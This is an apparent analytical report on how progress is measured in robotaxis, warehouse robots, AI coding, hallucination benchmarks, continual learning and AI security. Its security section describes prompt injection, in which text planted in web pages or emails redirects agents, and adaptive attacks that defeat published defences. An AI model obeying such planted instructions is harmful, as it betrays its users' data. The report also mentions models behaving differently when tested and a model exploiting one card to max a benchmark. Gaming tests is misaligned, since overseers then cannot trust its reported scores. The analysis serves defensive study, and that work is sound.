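When the software in a driverless Waymo car has low confidence about what to do, it sends a question to a remote human agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents do not steer the cars or watch them continuously, and that the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

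*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the results of a US Senate inquiry into seven self-driving companies. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. The report also describes how a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information, even though the car could reject bad advice.

California data give some idea of how often the cars need help. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides. The table below shows this alongside the crash figures.

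| Event | Average distance between events |
|---|---|
| Stop with remote help (California) | About 200 miles |
| Collision, however minor (California) | 166,000 miles |
| Crash with any reported injury (five areas) | 1.5 million miles |
| Crash with a serious injury or death (five areas) | About 90 million miles |

Waymo cars are thus very reliable at avoiding serious crashes but much less reliable at completing trips without help. The rate of remote help was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. If that rate stays the same, doubling the fleet's mileage will double the remote agents' work, unless each stop takes them less time.

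### The San Francisco power cut

One agent can serve dozens of cars because the cars usually need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and agents fell behind. Cars waited at intersections for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

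Such a system can cope for hours and then fail quickly, because a backlog builds once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose that 70 agents each need one minute per request, so together they can answer 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer. If requests rise by a third, to 80 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than eight minutes. Stalled cars can also block others, which may then need help too.

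Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help, though not all were at dark traffic lights. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops rather than cars.

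Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's crash rates don't include these incidents because they were not crashes.

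Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so that they ask for confirmation less often. These changes address the cause of this backlog, but a commentary at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, describes a harder problem. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

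Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) argues that broken traffic lights should be routine for self-driving cars. Waymo's cars could handle a single broken light, but problems arose when hundreds of cars reached broken lights on the same evening. An earthquake could cause the same problem on a larger scale and also cut the mobile connections the cars use to get help.

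### Robots in warehouses and laundries

Warehouse robots also rely on people to deal with exceptions, but those people are usually in the same building. Even picking robots, which succeed more than 99% of the time, need this help, because a 1% failure rate at 500 picks an hour would mean five failures an hour. A worker who looks after several robots can clear these failures, but a household would have nobody to do so while its owners were out.

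Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm with force sensors, puts goods into crowded fabric shelves and takes them out. Amazon introduced it in May 2025 and said it could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in the company's warehouses, at roughly the speed of its workers. People handle the rest. The 75% measures how much of the job the robot can attempt, so it cannot be compared with a 99% success rate on items already selected as suitable.

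Boston Dynamics' Stretch has a narrower job, unloading boxes from lorries and containers. The logistics company DHL has reported speeds of up to 700 boxes an hour, but this peak figure doesn't show how often the robot drops a box or needs help. DHL's decision in 2025 to deploy another 1,000 robots is better evidence, because it had already used Stretch in its own warehouses.

The robot that folded napkins with a 99.4% success rate came from DYNA, an American robotics company. Hotels and restaurants have many napkins and towels, all flat and similar, so they can give the robot the same task all day. The result is commercially useful, but it is weak evidence of how well the robot would fold a family's laundry.

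### Humanoid sales

Sales of humanoids have grown faster than any of these uses. Denain and Rivière estimated that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, it would rise from about 16,000 in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. But research and marketing, the main uses so far, do not require a capable robot. A laboratory may buy a humanoid because the robot cannot yet do useful work and needs study, and a shop may buy one to attract customers.

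Sales of humanoid robots can double without the robots becoming more capable, for example because of a lower price, a subsidy or a new group of curious buyers. Repeat orders from customers who use the robots for paid work would be stronger evidence of progress, especially if those customers reported how many hours the robots worked and how often people had to step in. The use of humanoids to plug in connectors at CATL's battery factories is closer to this kind of evidence than total shipments are.

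### Programmers who use AI

Software companies can start using a new AI system without building anything, and they already keep detailed records of their employees' work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that other developers usually review before accepting.

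The average number of pull requests a month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. Those methods probably understate a benefit that grows with use, but the company did not assign AI tools at random, so the exact effect remains uncertain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically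 uncertain.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. This makes the result on reversals less reassuring, because developers reverse a change when somebody notices a fault, and people were now looking less closely.

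Public AI projects show a milder version of this pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 analysis of code review at 224 organisations, found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts probably cause most of it.

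### How a faster step moves the bottleneck

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their work in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A simple formula shows how both figures can be true. If a step takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

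1 / (1 − f + f/s)

An increase of 180% makes s equal to 2.8. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, the formula gives 1.3, which matches the 30% rise. Even if coding took no time, releases would speed up by only 56%, because design, review, testing and decisions about what to build would take as long as before. The 36% is an illustration rather than a measurement, and 180% was the largest effect in the study. But the limit applies to any process whose other steps stay the same.

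When steps run in parallel, as when developers write new code while reviewers check earlier work, the slowest step limits output. Suppose a team can write 20 changes a week and review 25. If it doubles its writing speed to 40 changes a week, output rises only from 20 to 25, and 15 unreviewed changes pile up every week. The team can then hire reviewers, automate the review or accept changes with less checking. The company that He and colleagues studied did some of each.

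### What companies leave out

Companies decide which of their records to publish. Waymo announced its weekly ride figures while they were rising quickly, but its parent company, Alphabet, gave none in two successive earnings calls in 2026. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote operator served. Hubbard could calculate a rate of remote help only because California requires companies to report the data.

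Companies also choose where their machines work. Waymo picks its cities and paused its Bay Area service for about two days during storms in November 2026, so its crash rates contain little evidence about driving in such weather. He and colleagues studied a software company that paid for AI tools without a limit on use, and they regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

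Growth in use does not show that a service covers its costs. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Alphabet does not report Waymo's share of either figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether an extra ride reduces the loss or adds to it.

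## Tests of false answers and of learning from experience

Language models state false things as fact, and they do not get better at a job by doing it. People have complained about both problems for nearly as long as the models have existed. Both have persisted through many generations of models that improved quickly at almost everything else.

### How researchers count false answers

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student who guesses on a hard exam question instead of leaving it blank. They argue that ordinary statistics explain the errors, because a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some of each. Some errors may be unavoidable even in principle, but tests show how far a model is from making only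 those errors.

The simplest test uses short factual questions with one right answer each. The model can be right, be wrong or decline to answer, so one set of results can yield several "hallucination rates". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's published tests, covers a multilingual fact test of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and chose "unsure" for 55.2%, which leaves 32.7% right.

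| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 12.1% |
| Questions it did not get right | 18% |
| Questions it tried to answer | 27% |

The guide uses the first figure, the lowest among the models compared, and praises the model for responding "unsure" instead of giving a wrong answer. The last figure matters more to someone who has just received an answer, because more than a quarter of the answers were false.

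To test long answers, OpenAI takes thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and has a second AI model with web access look for false claims in the replies. The result can be reported as the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim, and the two differ a lot. If 0.8% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has about a 15% chance of containing at least one false claim.

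A third kind of test gives the model a document to summarise. The company Vectara measures the share of summaries that contain claims the document does not support. This tests faithfulness to a text rather than knowledge, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. According to CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, no model led both Vectara's test and a leading test of factual questions.

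### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the best strategy under this scoring is never to decline to answer, because declining always scores zero, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets four right, while the other responds "I don't know" to all 40.

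| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |
| Model that declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The usual score ranks the guessing model first, although it gives 36 false answers and the other model gives none. Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses c points and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 90% sure if the penalty is nine points.

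Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate public rankings to adopt this scoring. They think adding more hallucination tests would achieve little, because developers would still optimise their models for the main rankings.

Developers can apply the same idea in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes reinforcement learning experiments in which models earned a partial reward for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled this trade-off.

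The experiments used mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can mark. In everyday conversation, it is harder to establish whether a model should have declined to answer. The method also depends on how well the model can distinguish its doubtful answers from its sound ones. A model that could not estimate its own uncertainty would just decline more questions, including some it would have got right.

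### Is the rate of false answers falling?

The longest series of published figures comes from OpenAI. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) and Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40* report results from the company's own documents.

| Model | Claims that were false | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| **Figures from August 2025** | | |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | – |
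| GPT-5 | 9.6% | 44% fewer than GPT-4o |
| **Figures published with GPT-5.2** | | |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two parts of the table do not form one series. GPT-5 appears in both, with rates of 9.6% and 1.1%, because OpenAI tested different versions of it, probably under different conditions. Joining the two parts would suggest a sixteenfold fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but each like-for-like comparison shows a fall of roughly a quarter.

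The rate also did not fall steadily. The share of answers with a major error rose by 1.5 percentage points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, as much as it fell overall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Aigazine's "30 to 40 percent" reduction depends on comparing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2's share was 21% lower than that of GPT-5, released four months earlier. Three uneven results are too few to establish a trend, but at this rate the share would halve in about a year.

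The evidence for 2026 is less consistent. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks explained* reports that hallucinations "dropped sharply" when OpenAI replayed situations in which earlier models had given real users false answers. Such a test favours any new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of prompts, but they share only half of those failures. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time, although the two are equally accurate overall.

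OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra are also hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the company raised some of them without drawing attention to the change. According to a note on the company's announcement, each score is the highest the model achieved at any setting for reasoning time. A customer has to choose one setting and may not get the best score on every kind of task. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the model's technical documentation does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

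Anthropic's results point to a modest improvement. In one test, Anthropic asks a model questions that contain a false assumption and measures how often it fails to object. The rate was 24% for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 20% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these rates cannot be compared with those in its earlier reports.

Hallucination rates in summaries show no clear trend. In 2025, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported rates of 2.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for xAI's Grok 4 on Vectara's test. In 2026, CodingFleet's best-rated model for summaries, GPT-5.4 Mini, had a rate of 5.5%. Models may have become worse at summarizing, or the documents may have been harder. CodingFleet also found that a model's rate varied with the company hosting it. The open model Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of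 4.1% with one host and 4.9% with another, a relative gap almost as large as some of those between generations of models.

Low error rates are also hard to measure because the tests contain errors. If an AI grader wrongly rejects one true claim in 200, a perfectly accurate model would appear to have an error rate of 0.5%, more than half the rate reported for GPT-5.2. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks, although its chart label suggests that these rates cover only the 50 most suspicious questions in each.

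False answers to everyday prompts have therefore probably become rarer since 2024, but it is unclear how fast. These figures show nothing like the doubling every few months seen in task length.

### Error rates and total harm

The total number of false answers can stay the same or rise while the error rate falls, if people use the models more. The share of false claims fell by 27% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but if the models made 38% more claims over the same period, the number of false ones stayed the same. If a service's use doubles every year, its error rate must halve every year to keep the number of false answers constant.

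Harm also depends on whether people notice the errors. Suppose people check half of a model's answers and catch every error in those they check. If the error rate then halves but people trust the model more and check only a tenth of its answers, the share of all answers that mislead someone falls by only 10%. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people similarly reviewed a shrinking share of the code. The benefit also grows with use, so this doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefit. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs the error rate per answer, while a regulator concerned with the whole population needs the total number of errors.

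### Why models do not learn in use

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so each conversation starts from the same numbers, whatever happened in the last one. With continual learning, a system would make lasting improvements from its own experience after training ended.

Companies have several reasons to keep the weights fixed. One copy can serve all customers, which is much cheaper than storing and running a separate version for each. Further training on new material tends to damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned from one customer's data could reveal it to another. Tests done before release would also lose much of their value if the model kept changing. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a model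 able to learn on the job could acquire dangerous capabilities after its safety tests.

Developers use three substitutes:

| Substitute | What lasts | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Long context (the text a model can read at once) | Everything in the current session, until space runs out | Memory across sessions |
| Notes the model writes for itself | Facts and advice that fit into words | Skill that is hard to describe, or judgement about what to write down |
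| Retraining | New knowledge and skills in the weights | Quick learning from one person's work |

When the context fills up, the system replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. A larger context postpones compaction but does not always improve performance. Epoch AI compared five models on its board-game test, once with compaction at 250,000 tokens and once with compaction near each model's maximum. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points higher with the larger context, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower. The other three models also scored slightly higher with the smaller context.

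### EBR-bench

The test is called EBR-bench, after Earthborne Rangers, a game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose it because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and because it consists mostly of cards and text, so difficulty interpreting images is not the main obstacle. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced player two to four hours and contain 21 objectives.

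In the version Epoch AI released in July 2026, a model played this segment 10 or 30 times. It had the rules, a card database and a map, and it could keep notes. Only the last fifth of its games counted, so it could use the others to experiment.

The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 games, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

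Epoch AI traced much of the problem to a basic tactic. Each point of "fatigue" removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models also explored too little. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The main choices alone give 32 types of deck, but every model concentrated on a few. A guide written by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So in July the models had trouble both writing good advice and using it.

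### What changed by late 2026

Epoch AI soon improved the test, as described in its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. It began to run each model twice, once for ten games and once for only two, and scored each run by the better of its last two games. The difference between the two runs' scores is the model's learning score. This separates learning from initial skill, whereas a high final score could come from either.

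It also recruited 15 people and counted the 13 who stayed long enough. They played through a text interface like the models' and earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses of up to 50%. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

In September, GPT-6 Astra suddenly got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than the discovery of one trick. Several other leading models scored about the same without the card, so the ban probably did not distort comparisons with older results.

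The learning scores themselves rose within months:

| Time | Learning from practice |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Indistinguishable from zero, or negative |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 5 more objectives in one setting; other leading models: 2 to 3 |
| After the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2: almost as much as humans |

The last row comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which overturns the July result. The comparison may even favor people. Their learning scores are the difference between their results in the first two games and the last two, and they knew the early games did not count. If they took those games less seriously, their measured improvement is too large, though Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records of play.

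However, the models keep what they learned in their notes. Their weights don't change between games, so if the notes were deleted, they would start the next game as they started the first. Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It concluded that the test might measure continual learning but gave the models too little help to show it. Epoch AI declined to force models to tidy their notes because it considers tidying them unprompted part of the ability. It has since seen more capable models write better notes and get higher learning scores.

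How long the improvement continues is also unknown. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game tests in September because the extra games had consistently made little difference, but the models that learn best came out after that. People can need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers, and a job may involve years of practice without a list of 21 objectives to follow.

### How much data models need compared with people

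People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day encounters about 150 million by age 20. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 75,000 times as many.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. A child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The model learns dozens of languages and more facts than any person knows. But models also need many examples to learn narrow physical skills, and breadth can't explain that. Google DeepMind's shoelace robot, for example, needed thousands of demonstrations and still often failed.

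A trained model can nevertheless learn a new task from very little experience. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model chose notes to carry forward and invented a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans. The surrounding software greatly affects the score. In ARC Prize's results, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

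Astra needed few actions to learn each game, but only after training on an enormous amount of data. A person also brings years of experience to a new game, but that experience amounts to much less data. An employer may care most about the number of attempts a system needs on a new task. The amount of training data matters more in fields where data are scarce, such as robotics.

### Better engineering or a new method?

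Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, treat false answers largely as a problem of incentives that better scoring could reduce. The experiments with rewards for "I don't know" support this view. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* accepts that present incentives make hallucination worse, but argues that some would remain without them, and that models have no good way to separate what they do not know from what is inherently uncertain. Both views favor better scoring, but they differ on how much it will help. No major ranking's scores can yet settle that disagreement, because a model that declines to answer more often may have become more honest or merely more cautious.

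Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known critic of large language models on continual learning. In a podcast interview quoted in *LLMs suck at deep thinking part 3*, he objects that "large language models are about mimicking people", whereas a machine should act, see what happens and learn from that. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so models learn from the results of their own attempts during training, but his objection still applies to models after release.

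Epoch AI suggested a more mundane explanation in July, that AI companies had not made such games a priority and that focused training could probably improve performance on them. The rise in learning scores since then fits this explanation better than the view that language models cannot learn from practice at all. The rise does not refute Sutton, because the models improved by writing better notes. To refute him, they would have to keep what they learned after the notes were removed, or apply it to a different game.

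Researchers have also begun to let models change their own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan's team with an open 27-billion-parameter model. The model examined its graded answers to mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that had run out of space. It then weakened that pattern directly in its weights, without a training run. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The model corrected a bad habit rather than learning new mathematics, and it needed graded answers, which few jobs provide.

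## Tests of security and oversight

The questions in a fact test don't change as models improve. In computer security, however, attackers study each new defence and look for a way around it, so a defender can improve without becoming safer. Developers who check an AI system's behaviour face a related problem if the system detects that it is being tested and acts differently.

### Adversarial examples since 2013

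The longest record comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues changed images too slightly for people to notice, yet neural networks that had labelled the originals correctly mislabelled the altered versions. Researchers called these images adversarial examples and proposed many defences, most of which others soon broke. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and defeated six completely and one partly.

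The defence that has held up best is training on adversarial examples. A standard test uses small images in ten categories and limits how far the attacker may alter each one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues reached about 46% accuracy under attack in 2017, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024. The error rate therefore about halved, from 54% to 26%, in six to seven years. Without an attack, good networks get fewer than 1% of these images wrong. Defences have improved slowly, but these results cover only attackers who stay within the limit.

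### Prompt injection

AI agents face a similar problem in prompt injection. An outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads them obeys the outsider instead of its user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could leak data without any action by the user.

Companies publish technical documents called system cards with new models, and in them report how often such attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table adds later results that The Decoder, Cross and the technology news site VentureBeat took from system cards and other company reports.

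| Model | Test | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, before safeguards | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
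| GPT-6 Sol (2026) | Instructions given directly | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions planted in outside material | 2.87% |

The clearest improvement is from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, with Gray Swan's rate after 15 attempts falling by nearly two-thirds. The Opus 4.5 figures may come from a different Gray Swan test, so they do not extend that trend backwards. The two browser results are also hard to compare, because the 31% was measured without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

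The success rate of a single attack is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. Against Opus 4.5, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. These rates are lower than the 38% and 99% expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. In the same test, attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

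OpenAI's models resist direct attacks much better than instructions planted in outside material. GPT-6 Sol failed about 290 times as often against planted instructions, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier model. Planted instructions matter more for agents, whose work consists largely of reading what strangers wrote.

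Comparing companies is harder still. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 does not break down attack success by type of agent or show how it changes with repeated attempts. Meta instead tests separate protective software, which cut the rate of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. VentureBeat objects that this tests the software on a benchmark rather than the model in the products where people would use it.

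Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, analysed a public competition in which outsiders made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents based on 22 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, but most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more secure. In an informal challenge in 2026, an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attempts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, credits companies' work on training models to resist such attacks.

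### Why defences fail against attackers who adapt

Suppose a filter blocks 99 of the 100 attacks in a fixed test, for a measured failure rate of 1%. An attacker who discovers the remaining attack can repeat it and succeed every time. The test measures the average over existing attacks, while security depends on the best attack an opponent can find. The defender also has to commit first, and once the product is on sale, attackers can try repeatedly and change their approach after each failure.

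*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. The reported success rate of attacks had been near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

Statistics cannot close this gap, because the 3/n rule for robot demonstrations assumes that future attempts resemble past ones. After 6,000 failed attempts, the rule would put the success rate below 0.05%, but a more skilled attacker's attempts would not resemble those 6,000. Willison likewise warns that the failures provide "no guarantees".

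Developers have started to build adaptation into their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored near the maximum on the common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to search for weaknesses through self-play, in which an attacking and a defending model improve against each other. This can expose flaws before release, but the attacker's success rate is relative, like an Elo rating. If both models improve equally, the rate stays flat even if both have become much stronger. The hours or dollars an attacker spends per success would be easier to track over time. This measure has a true zero, and a defender can compare it with the value of the stolen data.

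### Whether prompt injection can be fully solved

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning. Its reason, as summarised by the AI security website SuperAlign, is that current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. Ordinary databases had a comparable weakness, which engineers largely fixed by sending commands and data through separate channels. But a language model receives both as one stream of text and has to judge from the content which parts to obey.

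Anthropic is more optimistic about its own products and describes Opus 5 as nearly immune to attacks there. This is compatible with the official warnings, because a company can make successful attacks rare without ruling them out. The remaining risk matters most where a single successful attack would do serious harm. Willison accepts that attacks have become much harder but still advises against using such systems where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

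A company can limit the damage when a model fails by restricting what the agent can do. An agent that reads strangers' emails but has no way to send anything cannot forward private files, whatever instructions it follows. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, so companies have to trade security against the range of work they hand over. As attacks succeed less often, companies will gradually be able to hand over more work, but the trade-off will remain while attackers can keep trying.

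### Understanding what happens inside a model

Developers check models mostly by reading their output and recording their actions. Interpretability research tries to explain the calculations inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of the "tantalizing possibility" that this research could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Early researchers hoped to give each neuron a simple description, such as "responds to car wheels". But they found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, including a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.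 Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts before they studied the first.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that much of the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to discover some of the original examples. On re-examination, the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Other neurons come to respond to associated patterns during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

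Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they come from different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

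Other researchers have found independent support for parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that explanations based on neurons need no more parts than those based on the concepts a second network extracts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. More typically, a neuron makes the same contribution in unrelated contexts. One, for instance, helps a model produce the name "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for the software John the Ripper.

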